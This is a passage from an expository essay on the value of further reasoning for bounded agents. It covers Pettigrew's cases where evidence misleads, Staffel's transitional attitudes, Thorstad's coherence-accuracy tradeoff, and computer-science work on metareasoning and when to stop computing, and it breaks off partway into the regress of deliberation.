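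Now suppose you care whether the hour is odd or even. If the hand is at 2, two of the three hours you have left open are odd, so your credence that the hour is odd rises to 2/3, although it is even. Wherever the hand is, looking raises your credence in the wrong answer to 2/3. The table shows how looking affects your accuracy and your chance of winning a bet if you can choose which side to take.

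| | Without looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Brier inaccuracy about the hour, summed over the twelve | 0.917 | 0.667 |
| Brier inaccuracy about whether the hour is odd | 0.25 | 0.444 |
| Chance of winning a bet on 1–6 against 7–12 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of winning a bet on odd against even | 1/2 | 0 |

These figures are the same for all twelve positions of the hand, so you know before looking that you will become more accurate about the hour and less accurate about whether it is odd. Pettigrew concludes that you should look if you will bet on which half of the dial the hand is in, and shouldn't if you will bet on whether the hour is odd or even.

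Other philosophers try to avoid the problem. Miriam Schoenfield proved that the best plan for updating is to conditionalize on the fact that you received your evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. With the hand at 2, you would become certain that it was at 2. The value of information theorem then holds for every kind of evidence, including false and overlapping evidence. But it is unclear whether anyone can follow this plan, since it requires knowing what your evidence is, and in this example you don't. Bernhard Salow argues that such situations cannot arise, and Dmitri Gallow proposes a different rule for updating. Pettigrew accepts that such situations can arise and that you should conditionalize in the usual way. On his view, the mistake is to look at the clock when you care about a question it will mislead you about.

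In another of Pettigrew's examples, a headscarf is red, rose, peach or orange, and you have credence 1/4 in each. You can look at it in poor light. If it is red or rose, you will learn that it is red, rose or peach. If it is peach or orange, you will learn that it is rose, peach or orange. As with the clock, you will not be able to tell which of these you have learned. Somebody then offers you a bet that pays £4 if the headscarf is rose or peach and loses £6 otherwise.

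Before looking, you have credence 1/2 that the headscarf is rose or peach, so you expect to lose £1 on the bet and would decline it. After looking, your credence will be 2/3 whatever the color, so you will expect to gain £0.67 and will accept. You can work out in advance that looking will make you accept a bet on which you now expect to lose £1, so you would pay up to £1 not to look. Looking also raises your expected inaccuracy about whether the headscarf is rose or peach, from 0.25 to 0.278.

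### When to trust a later credence

To avoid these cases, an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might end up with, but meeting this requirement is not enough. The headscarf case fails it, since no average of 2/3 and 2/3 is 1/2. Pettigrew explains that in any case that fails, there is some pair of options where the agent would choose one now and the other after learning, whatever she learned. The clock case meets the requirement, because averaging the twelve possible results with equal weights gives back exactly the credences you started with, yet you still lose the bet on odd or even if you look.

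The economist John Geanakoplos found weaker conditions on the evidence that are enough for the theorem, whatever the agent's credences and whatever decision she faces:

- The evidence is always true.
- If two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one of them entails the other.
- If the agent's evidence leaves a world open, then the evidence she would have in that world rules out everything that her actual evidence rules out.

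The clock example violates the last two conditions. "1, 2 or 3" and "2, 3 or 4" overlap, but neither entails the other. When the hand is at 2, your evidence lets you rule out 4 but not 3. If the hand were at 3, you could not rule out 4. Nilanjan Das has given similar conditions.

Kevin Dorst and co-authors instead constrain how the agent's present credences relate to her later ones. Their condition, Total Trust, applies to any quantity and any threshold. For example, on the supposition that after learning she will expect at least 5 millimeters of rain in Santiago next May, she must now expect at least 5 millimeters. They prove that Total Trust holds exactly when the agent would never prefer to decide without the evidence. Benjamin Levinstein showed that a simpler condition holds exactly when she expects her later credences to be at least as accurate as her present ones, under a broad class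 of strictly proper measures. The condition is that for any sentence X and any number t, on the supposition that her later credence in X will be at least t, her present credence in X must be at least t.

Levinstein's condition makes it easy to see what the bad cases have in common:

| Case | Supposition about the later credence | Present credence on that supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible check, verdict treated as certain | Credence 1 that the lemma is false | 0.31 |
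| Clock | Credence of at least 2/3 that the hour is odd | 0 |
| Headscarf | Credence of at least 2/3 that it is rose or peach | 1/2 |
| Fallible check, verdict treated as evidence | Credence of at least 0.97 in the lemma | 0.973 |

The present credence is high enough only in the last row. In the other three rows, the agent can predict that she will become more confident than is justified.

Only some proof attempts are like these cases. When the result is a symbol on a page, such as a row of a truth table or a digit of pi, the possible results don't overlap and the reasoner can see which one she has, so the original theorem applies unless she makes a slip. Reasoning that ends in a hunch or a rough estimate is more like the clock case. After some mental arithmetic, the mathematician may sense that an equation has about forty solutions but be unable to say exactly which numbers she has ruled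 out.

A more worrying case than the headscarf is one where she is fond of a conjecture. If an hour's work goes well, she will count that in its favor, and if it goes badly, she will blame the difficulty of the problem and remember the parts that went well. She can therefore predict that she will end the hour more confident, whatever happens. Salow and Das call an inquiry biased if the inquirer knows beforehand that it will raise her credence in some claim. To guard against this, she can write down before she starts which results would count against the conjecture, and by how much. This helps to make her possible results a partition and commits her to responding properly to each of them.

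In some attempts, the evidence overlaps but does no harm. Externalist philosophers hold that someone in a good situation can have better evidence than someone in a bad one, even if the two situations seem the same from the inside. Suppose that following a valid proof shows the mathematician that a lemma is true, whereas following a subtly flawed one leaves her unable to tell. Her evidence is then either "the proof is valid" or "the proof is valid or flawed", and the first entails the second, so Geanakoplos's conditions hold. If she starts with credence 0.9 that the lemma is true and its proof valid, and otherwise thinks that the lemma is false, reading the proof lowers her expected inaccuracy from 0.09 to 0.081. This improvement depends on her credence staying at 0.9 when the proof is flawed. If flawed proofs convince her as completely as valid ones do, her expected inaccuracy rises to 0.10,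 and she would do better not to read the proof.

### Stopping in the middle

A bounded agent may also have to decide when she is halfway through her reasoning. Staffel argues in *Suspension in Inquiry* that the attitudes people form in the middle of reasoning are of a different kind from their conclusions. Her example is a detective, Fletcher, whose evidence already shows that the gardener is the murderer. Fletcher would need another couple of hours of thought to see this, and a DNA result is due tomorrow, so she goes home undecided. That seems reasonable, but on standard theories of justification she should have the attitude her total evidence supports, which is high confidence that the gardener did it.

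Staffel resolves this by distinguishing terminal attitudes from transitional ones, which she later developed in the book *Unfinished business* (2025). A terminal attitude is the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. It is fairly stable, and people assert it, act on it and use it as a premise elsewhere. A transitional attitude is the reasoner's evolving view of a question while she is still working on it. It is rational if she is using a suitable method and the attitude fits the evidence she has considered so far and the way she has considered it. Fletcher's indecision is rational by this standard, though it would not be if she had been consulting horoscopes. People typically do not act on transitional attitudes unless an interruption or a deadline forces them to.

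Suppose Jonas has filled in three of the four rows of his truth table, all of them true, when someone offers him a bet on whether the formula is a tautology and wants an answer at once. Pettigrew says that Jonas should use his present credence of 1/2 rather than the 1/16 he started with, provided that each step so far was worth taking. By Jonas's original credences, finishing the table would have been best, but he also expected completing three rows to leave him more accurate than completing none.

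Staffel also lets an interrupted reasoner act on a transitional attitude, so the two views differ less than they may seem to. The remaining dispute is whether doing so is in any way second-rate. Pettigrew's proviso matters here because a series of steps can be worthwhile even if some of the steps, taken alone, are not. He compares this to dental treatment, where one procedure may leave the patient worse off until the next one is done.

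The headscarf can illustrate this too. If it is red or rose, you would learn from a second light that it is red, rose or orange. If it is peach or orange, you would learn that it is red, peach or orange. After looking in both lights, you have narrowed it down to two colors, your credence that it is rose or peach is back to 1/2, and you decline the bet, as you would have at the start. But if someone interrupts you after the first light and makes you decide, your credence is 2/3, and acting on it means taking a bet that you originally expected to lose you £1.

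Pettigrew says he has no satisfactory answer to what you should do. The best argument for the natural advice, to use all the evidence you have, is the value of information theorem, which fails here. Starting to look would be worthwhile only if you were confident enough of finishing. For example, if looking in both lights is worth £1 to you for some other reason, and stopping after the first would cost you £1, the chance of an interruption must be less than one half for starting to be worthwhile.

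Something similar can happen in mathematics when someone considers one side of a question before the other. Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.8 in a conjecture, and plans to spend half an hour collecting reasons to believe it and then half an hour looking for counterexamples. She knows from experience that the first half hour will raise her credence to about 0.9, whatever she finds. A perfect reasoner would allow for this as she went along, but most people don't. If she has to stop after the first half hour, she would do better to bet as if her credence were still 0.8. Jonas has no such reason to distrust his halfway credence. So whether a halfway credence is fit to act on seems to depend on whether the reasoner could have trusted it in advance, not on the mere fact that the reasoning is unfinished.

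Staffel also argues against the view that reasoning gives a person new evidence, though that view would explain more simply why Fletcher may be undecided now and confident later. Suppose that to be justified in a conclusion, you need to see that your total evidence supports it. If what you have seen then becomes part of your evidence, you need to see that the enlarged total supports the conclusion, and so on without end. This regress doesn't seem to threaten Pettigrew's approach. Although he treats reasoning much like gathering evidence, he doesn't also require agents to see that their evidence supports what they conclude.

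### Coherent methods and accurate ones

A reasoner who spends her hour making her beliefs consistent with one another, rather than working on a particular question, may not make them more accurate. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that accuracy and consistency often conflict for bounded agents.

One example involves judging which of two cities is larger from cues such as whether it has an airport. A simple rule called "take the best" goes through the cues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favors either city. A more careful version keeps a running tally and stops only when one city is ahead by two cues. Suppose three cities score as follows, with the most reliable cue first:

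| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The simple rule ranks C above B and B above A, which is consistent. The careful rule uses more of the evidence, but ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. These judgments cannot all be true, but they cannot all be false either. The simple rule, by contrast, is wrong about all three pairs if the real order, from largest to smallest, is A, B, C. Thorstad expects the careful rule to be more accurate over many such comparisons, because a high score on one cue can't outweigh everything else. The same could happen to someone using rough tests to compare three large numbers.

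Inconsistency can also come from using more than one method. Suppose you buy cereal every week for your Aunt Edna. You could apply a quick rule about her tastes each time, or you could think hard every few months and rely on memory in between. With the second plan, you may judge from memory one week that she prefers the muesli, then judge the next week, after fresh thought, that she prefers the granola. These judgments conflict, because nothing relevant has changed between them. Using the quick rule every time avoids this conflict, but you may go on buying the muesli long after the maker has shrunk the box and raised the price. A mathematician who reworks some of her old results but relies on memory for the rest runs the same risk of inconsistency.

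It is puzzling that becoming more coherent can make a reasoner less accurate, because theorems closely link coherence to accuracy. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a lemma and 0.6 in its negation. Her total Brier inaccuracy is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether the lemma is true or false. If she moves both credences to 0.5, it falls to 0.50. Under a range of measures, moving an incoherent set of credences straight toward the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate in every logically possible world.

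Thorstad answers that those theorems compare finished sets of credences without accounting for how anyone arrives at them. A person who notices that two of her credences conflict should fix them. But to avoid conflicts in general, she would have to use fewer methods, consider less information or never reopen a question, which would tend to make her less accurate. Simple creatures, by contrast, are very consistent. Researchers have found some human-like inconsistencies in bonobos and starlings, but no credible ones in plants.

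This counts against the popular view that bounded agents should be as coherent as they can. It also limits how far they can rely on the value of information theorem, which assumes that the agent's credences are coherent over her open worlds and that she always updates by the same rule. If she switches between a quick rule and a careful one, her present credences may be a poor basis for predicting the effects of further thought.

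### More accurate and worse off

In two further cases, reasoning has negative value even though the agent expects it to make her more accurate. One depends on her attitude to risk. Imagine a lottery with a hundred tickets, in which two distant digits of pi, not yet computed, have fixed the number on yours. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices of the following kind:

- You can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100.
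- You can have £1 million on tickets 90 to 100 and nothing otherwise, or £5 million on tickets 91 to 100 and nothing otherwise.

Many people would take the certain £1 million in the first choice and go for the £5 million in the second. Suppose you would too, and a free computation would tell you whether your number is above 89. If it is, both choices become a choice between a certain £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. If you would then take the certain million, the computation might make you give up the gamble you now prefer in the second choice. If you would then gamble, it might make you give up the certain million you now prefer in the first. If your number is 89 or lower, the two options in each choice pay the same, so the computation gains you nothing. So in at least one of the choices, you would pay not to have the computation done.

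An agent who maximizes expected utility never has both preferences. Lara Buchak's theory allows both, because it lets a cautious agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Pettigrew explains that, under theories of this kind, it is not always best to gather free evidence, even when the evidence is true and forms a partition. But these theories give no reason to doubt that the computation would make the agent more accurate.

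The other case arises when other people respond to someone's reasoning. Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.5 in a lemma, and a more skeptical colleague offers to sell her a ticket for 4 units that pays 10 if the lemma is true. She expects to gain 1 unit by buying it. If she could settle the lemma in secret, she would buy the ticket only if the lemma was true, so she would expect to gain 3. But if the colleague can see that she has settled it, he will withdraw the offer, and she will gain nothing. So settling the lemma openly costs her 1 unit on average, even though it takes no effort and leaves her with a perfectly accurate belief. The theorem doesn't apply, because her reasoning has changed which acts are available.

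## Choosing the next computation and when to stop

The value of information calculation shows whether a given piece of reasoning is worth the time it takes, but a reasoner usually has several to choose from. The mathematician could test her lemma on small cases, look for a proof, or find out more about the detour that avoids it. Each of these affects the value of the others, and after any of them she can stop and return to her longer proof. Computer scientists use the term "metareasoning" for reasoning about which reasoning to do. They usually treat it as a decision problem in which the options are to perform one of the available computations or to stop.

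*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the approach to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control how a chess program searches through possible moves.

### A better answer or an earlier one

A medical example in Horvitz (1987), *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, shows why stopping early can be best. A patient in intensive care develops breathing problems, and a computer has to decide whether to start a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition, which the computer estimates by random simulation. The estimate gets more precise the longer the simulation runs, but the patient gets worse in the meantime.

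Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from 1 toward 0 as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then declines. The computer should stop at the peak, although running longer would still improve the estimate.

Urgency also affects which method is best. Suppose that after t minutes a thorough method gives an answer worth 1 − 0.8ᵗ, and a rough method gives one worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.3ᵗ), before any loss from delay. The table shows the highest value each method can achieve if the reasoner stops after a whole number of minutes.

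| Method | If the answer loses 5% of its value each minute | If it loses 30% each minute |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.55, after 8 minutes | 0.18, after 2 minutes |
| Rough | 0.50, after 3 minutes | 0.29, after 1 minute |

The thorough method is better when there is time, even though it takes longer to reach its peak, but the rough one is better in an emergency. Horvitz adds that under severe time pressure, a stored rule of thumb may be worth more than any computed answer.

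### The value of a computation

In many cases the cost of delay can simply be subtracted. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) then defines the expected value of a computation as the increase in the utility of acting, minus the cost of the computation. If the computation C might have any of several results r, this can be written as

value of C = (sum over r of P(r) × U(r)) − U(now) − cost of C.

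Here U(now) is the expected utility of the best act given the agent's current credences, and U(r) is the expected utility of the best act after result r. The value is positive exactly when the agent must reason first under Pettigrew's inequality.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a working procedure in the late 1980s and set it out in a 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, states it in two steps:

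1. Keep performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value.
2. Take the act that now has the highest expected utility.

On this approach, thinking about an act is useful only if it might change which act looks best. Suppose the best act so far has expected utility α, and a computation will revise the estimate for another act to x. The agent gains x − α if x is above α, and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit of the computation is the average gain over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If no possible result puts x above α, the computation has no benefit, however uncertain the agent is about the other act.

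Russell tested the procedure on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. Russell's program won six of eight games against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in the number of positions examined.

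### Beliefs as states, computations as moves

The formula above values a computation as if the agent will act straight afterwards. Usually the agent can go on thinking, and the later computations may be where most of the benefit lies. Hay and colleagues account for this by describing metareasoning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. It has four parts:

- A state is what the agent believes after the computations it has done so far.
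- The available moves are the remaining computations, and stopping.
- Each computation has a cost and leads to a new state, with probabilities given by the agent's present beliefs.
- Stopping ends the process, and the agent receives the expected utility of the act that then looks best.

Let V(b) be the most that an agent with beliefs b can expect, after costs. Then V(b) is the larger of two numbers:

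- U(b), the expected utility of acting now.
- The highest value, over all available computations C, of (the average of V(b′) over the beliefs b′ that C might lead to) − cost of C.

The agent should stop when the first number is at least as large as the second. The time already spent affects these numbers only through what the agent has learned.

The mathematician might run one cycle of the procedure using the simpler formula, which looks only one computation ahead. She has credence 0.8 in the lemma, so building on it is worth 6 units and the detour is worth 5.

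1. She lists what she could do next. For 0.2 units she can have a computer test the lemma on small cases. For another 0.2 she can work out the detour in more detail.
2. She forecasts the results. If the lemma is false, she thinks the test has an even chance of finding a counterexample, so the overall chance of one is 0.1. Otherwise her credence will rise to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The detour, she thinks, will turn out to be worth either 3 or 7 units, with equal probability.
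3. She works out what she would do after each result. A counterexample would send her to the detour, for 5 units. Without one she would build on the lemma, for about 7.8. The test therefore gives her 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7.78 = 7.5 on average, a gain of 1.5, or 1.3 after the cost. Working out the detour gains her 1 unit if it is worth 7 and nothing if it is worth 3. That is 0.5 on average, or 0.3 after the cost.
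4. She runs the test, which has the higher value, and revises her credences. Suppose it finds no counterexample.
5. She values the remaining computations again. Building on the lemma is now worth 7.8, which is more than the detour could be worth, so working out the detour has become a waste of 0.2 units. If a larger test would catch only a tenth of the counterexamples that the first one missed, it would gain her about 0.17, which is less than it costs. She stops and builds on the lemma.

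The detour was worth investigating at the start and wasn't by the end, although she had learned nothing new about it.

### Looking only one step ahead

Hay and colleagues call the rule she followed the myopic policy. It treats each computation as if it were the last, which makes it easy to apply but can stop an agent from starting reasoning that is well worth doing.

For example, Jonas begins his truth table with credence 1/16 that the formula is a tautology, and each true row doubles it. Suppose he cares only about his Brier inaccuracy, and each row he checks carries a penalty of 0.01 on the same scale. The table shows his situation after each true row. He would stop at a false row, since it would show that the formula is not a tautology.

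| Rows true so far | Reduction in expected inaccuracy from one more row | Expected loss if he stops now | Expected loss if he carries on until the question is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0586 | 0.0188 |
| 1 | 0.0156 | 0.1094 | 0.0175 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |

At the start, doing one row would lower his expected inaccuracy by about 0.004 but carry a penalty of 0.01, so under the myopic policy he does no rows. Suppose instead that he plans to work until he finds a false row or completes the table. He is certain to do the first row, and the chance that he needs the second is 1 in 2, the third 1 in 4 and the fourth 1 in 8. That is 1.875 rows on average, for a penalty of 0.0188. The plan removes all of his expected inaccuracy, 0.0586, so it leaves him about 0.04 better off.

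The myopic policy goes wrong only at the first row. If somebody else filled in that row and it was true, he would finish the table under the policy, because every later row is worth more than 0.01. Looking two rows ahead wouldn't make him start, since the first two rows would gain him 0.0117 and cost 0.015 on average. He would have to look three rows ahead. The policy is wrong at any cost between 1/256 and 1/32 per row.

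Russell and Wefald knew of this weakness from the beginning. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they showed that the assumption behind the rule does not hold in general, though their Othello program used it and still beat alpha-beta. The rule works well when each computation gains less than the one before, which is often true of simulations but much less often of proofs. If a theorem needs four lemmas, proving the first three may change nothing the reasoner would do, while proving the fourth gives her the theorem.

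### What an optimal reasoner would do

Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic policy may stop too early but never continues computing when the best possible policy would stop. Stopping is correct if the myopic policy would stop both now and in every state that the agent could reach by thinking further. Jonas's case doesn't meet this condition, because the policy would have him continue after one true row.

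They also proved a limit on how much an optimal reasoner should expect to think. Let c be the cost of each computation. Then the expected number of computations is at most

(value of perfect information) / c.

No amount of thinking can gain the agent more than perfect information would. If the expected loss from the time spent thinking were greater than that, the agent would do better to stop at once. Settling the lemma was worth 3 units to the mathematician at the start, so if each half hour of thinking loses her 0.5 units, a sensible plan takes at most six half hours on average.

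The limit applies only to the average. Suppose a programmer has two methods for solving a hard equation, and a solution is worth 1 unit. The first method works half the time. The second works either one third or two thirds of the time, and she thinks these are equally likely. She can test the second method on practice problems, each of which reduces her payoff by 0.005. Her best policy is to keep testing until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

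Perfect information about the second method would be worth 1/12 of a unit, the cost of between 16 and 17 tests. But each pair of tests has a 4 in 9 chance of giving one success and one failure, which cancel out and leave further testing exactly as worthwhile as it was at the start. She has about a 1 in 660 chance of doing more than 16 tests, and so spending more than perfect information was worth, without having made a mistake. This example adapts one by Hay and colleagues, who conclude that an optimal policy may spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. The same could happen to a mathematician whose evidence for and against a conjecture keeps balancing out.

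In some problems, an optimal policy never runs more than a fixed number of simulations. If one option has a known success rate and the agent initially considers every success rate for the other equally likely, the policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c = 0.01.

A further result affects any attempt to rank questions. It would be convenient to give each question a score of its own and always work on the one with the highest score. A famous theorem by John Gittins shows that such scores exist for certain gambling problems with several slot machines. Hay and colleagues show that they need not exist for computations. In their example there are three acts:

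- The first is worth 1.5 or −1.5, with equal probability.
- The second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability.
- The third has a known value.

The agent can find out what either of the first two acts is worth, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the third act is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first act first, because that plan has a net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third act is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, for a net value of 1.20 rather than 1.14. If the second act turns out badly, the agent has poor alternatives unless the third is good. So which of two approaches to her proof the mathematician should investigate first can depend on a third approach about which she has nothing to learn.

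Slot machines are a poor model of thinking for another reason. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, and so has a reason to avoid machines that look bad, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues tested a Go program that took account of this difference when choosing which first moves to simulate. It also stopped early when further simulations seemed to be worth little, and saved the unused ones for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64 percent of its games against a version that chose simulations as if the moves were slot machines.

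### How hard the choice is

An optimal policy can be hard to find even when we know what it is. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three simple versions of the problem are hard.

In the first, an agent divides its time among several problems and can predict perfectly how much progress it would make on each. The example is a newspaper that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for savings of 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city, for savings of 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the program makes no progress on the third city until it has done a lot of computing.

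This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and none exists unless P = NP. The proof shows that it is at least as hard as choosing which items to pack in a knapsack of limited capacity. The choice would be easy if each additional hour on a problem always achieved less than the one before. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that algorithms often have a setup phase with no visible progress, and the same is true of a mathematician who has to learn a new technique first.

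The result is less discouraging for someone with one hour and a few questions. She can divide the hour into twelve five-minute blocks and work out the best use of one block, then two, and so on up to twelve. This takes little calculation, but she can't predict her progress, which is the main difficulty.

The other two problems involve such uncertainty. In one, the agent has to choose among several acts and can spend time testing some of them first. Even if each act has at most one test and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1, deciding which to test first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

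In the other, the agent wants to find out which of several possibilities is true and must choose its tests in order. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Identifying a staircase is worth 2 units and identifying a hole is worth 1, since the robot can then cross safely. Otherwise it must walk away and gets nothing. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound, or whether there is a way around.

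With time for one test, the robot should ask whether it is indoors, which is worth 1/3 of a unit. With time for two, it should start by dropping an object and let the result determine the second test, which is worth 5/12. If it starts with either of the other tests, it can expect only 1/3. Dropping the object can never identify the gap alone, so a myopic robot would assign that test no value. In general, finding the best testing strategy is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every NP problem, and most computer scientists believe it also contains harder ones.

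Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning. The results show that an agent can't always follow the policy that decision theory recommends, and so often needs an approximation. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, suggests that for a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning would often be worse than none, because working out the best sequence of computations can take longer than doing some unnecessary computations. A limited amount of metareasoning may be better than either.

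### Learning an approximation

An agent that faces many similar problems can learn from experience how far to trust its short-sighted estimates. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, start from the observation that the benefit of a computation, with the option of continuing afterwards, usually lies between two numbers that are easier to work out. The lower one is the benefit of doing that computation and then acting. The upper one is the benefit of perfect information. They estimate the value of a computation as

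w₁ × (benefit of one step) + w₂ × (benefit of perfect information) + w₃ × (benefit of perfect information about what the computation concerns) − w₄ × cost.

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the time later computations will take. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that give the best results.

For Jonas, the one-step benefit of the first row is 0.0039 and perfect information is worth 0.0586. If he averages these and subtracts the cost twice, his estimate is 0.031 − 0.02 = 0.011. This is positive, so he starts on the table. If the first row is true, his estimate for the second is higher.

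Callaway and colleagues compared their method with several others. In one set of problems, an agent chose among two to five options after simulating them. In another, it planned a route through a branching tree. The scores are average rewards minus a penalty for computing, and the planning scores are per step.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
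| Assume that all further thinking will concern the same option | 0.656 | 0.368, with an adapted version |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Look one computation ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose neural network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The second method is Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy. The learned method came within 1 percent of the optimum on the first set of problems and within 2 percent on the small trees for which Callaway and colleagues could compute the optimum. Always computing as much as possible was by far the worst method on both.

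Choosing a computation also takes time, which these scores leave out. Callaway and colleagues counted this time in a further test, in which an official has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, and choosing which one to run takes a few milliseconds, so the time spent choosing hardly matters. The learned method led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

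All of these are artificial problems in which the agent knows exactly the possible results of each computation and how likely each one is. A mathematician looking for a proof doesn't know this, and the problems she has solved before may be a poor guide to the next one. The approach seems more promising for routine logical questions, such as when deciding how long to run a solver on one of thousands of similar equations.

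### Accurate answers and good actions

So far Jonas has wanted an accurate credence. Suppose instead that he must answer yes or no, and gets 1 unit for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. At the start he would say no, and expects to be right with probability 15/16. Finding the first row true would raise his credence to 1/8, and finding it false would lower it to 0. He would still say no in both cases, so checking that row alone is worth nothing.

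The same is true of the first two rows together, and even of the first three, which would leave him at 1/2 and indifferent between the answers. But completing the table would raise his chance of a correct answer from 15/16 to 1. With 0.01 units deducted per row, the full plan gains him 0.0625 and loses him 0.0188 on average, a net gain of about 0.044, which is slightly more than before. He therefore has to look ahead to the end of the table to find a reason to start, whereas looking three rows ahead was enough when the goal was accuracy.

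An agent that wants only to make a good decision can badly underestimate the value of a computation if it doesn't look far enough ahead, because partial progress may have no value to it. An agent that wants accurate credences assigns some value to any result that might change them.

The two aims can also require stopping at different points. Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.97 in the lemma, and the only remaining test she has time to run would lower this to 0.9 at worst. She will build on the lemma whatever the result, so the test is worthless for that decision, even if it takes no time. It would still improve her expected accuracy, so she has a reason to run it if accuracy matters to her.

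The same mathematics covers the accuracy case. We can treat each possible credence as an act, with its Brier inaccuracy as a penalty. Because the Brier measure is strictly proper, the act with the highest expected utility is to report the credence one actually has. The bound on the expected number of computations and the results about the myopic policy then also apply.

### When a question is closed

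Many philosophers hold that an inquiry is over once the inquirer knows the answer. Woodard pointed out in 2022 that this makes double-checking puzzling. If people close a question only when they know the answer, and they shouldn't inquire into what they already know, then they should never double-check a result. Woodard thinks that they still may.

Avery Archer and Christopher Willard-Kyle argue that knowledge can't be where inquiry ends, because an inquirer who knows something can nearly always come to believe it more securely or by a more reliable method. For example, a mathematician who knows a theorem from her own proof can find a second proof, or put the first into a form that a computer can check.

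Pettigrew agrees, but thinks an inquirer should still stop when something else she could do has a higher expected value. He adds that even philosophers who value knowledge rather than accuracy need some numerical measure of how good a state of knowledge is. For example, a detective who knows that the suspect was at the scene can make sure of it or look for a motive instead. To choose, she has to compare how much each would improve her state of knowledge.

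In the mathematician's decision about the lemma, if her credence in it is p, and p is at least 0.75, settling the question is worth 15 × (1 − p) units to her. This is 3 units at 0.8, 0.15 at 0.99, and 0.015 at 0.999. The value stays above zero while she has any doubt, but it soon becomes too small to justify even a quick check. The credence at which she should stop depends on what is at stake. If she would lose 1,000 units instead of 10 by building on a false lemma, settling the question would be worth about 1 unit even at 0.999.

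Knowing the answer therefore seems to be the wrong test for when to stop. A reasoner may reasonably stop before she knows, if a check would take too long or couldn't change her plans, or continue afterwards if a mistake would be disastrous. Pettigrew also describes inquirers who abandon a sensible inquiry because their circumstances change, such as a detective who is working through a day's worth of camera footage and switches to DNA tests when she learns they are much cheaper than she thought. Similarly, someone checking hundreds of cases by hand should stop when she finds a program that will check them for her.

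A closed question can also be worth reopening even when nobody has found a mistake. In Pettigrew's example, a traveler packs a bottle of hot sauce and is 99 percent sure it is in the bag. Three days later the traveler has only a memory of packing it, which supports a credence of 90 percent, and looking again may be worthwhile. If the mathematician's credence in an old lemma has fallen in the same way, settling it again is worth 1.5 units rather than 0.15. Settling it again can also become worth more because other people have begun to rely on the lemma.

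Suppose she has just finished a new proof of the lemma and has credence 0.96 that it is correct. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the lemma is false if the proof contains a mistake. A careful rereading takes time worth 0.1 units and catches a mistake 70 percent of the time. Before subtracting that 0.1, the first rereading is worth 15 × 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.42 units. If she finds nothing, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.012, and a second rereading is worth 0.13. A third would be worth only 0.04, less than the 0.1 it takes, so she should reread twice and then stop. The myopic policy is safe here because each clean reading makes the next one worth less.

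These figures assume that a mistake she missed the first time is no harder to catch the second time. If her second reading would catch only 10 percent of the mistakes she missed, it is worth less than 0.02 units, and she should stop after the first. But if a colleague would catch 70 percent of those mistakes, a reading by the colleague is still worthwhile, even after subtracting the same 0.1 units for the reading.

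## Deciding how to decide: the regress of deliberation

When the mathematician worked out that a third rereading of her proof was not worth the time, the calculation took time too, and she left that out. It is tempting to say that she should have justified the calculation as well, but this leads to an argument that she can never start reasoning:

1. A reasoner may carry out a piece of reasoning only if she has already worked out that it is worth more than it costs.
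2. Working that out is itself a piece of reasoning, and it takes time or effort.
3. So before any piece of reasoning she must have completed another, and before that another, without end.
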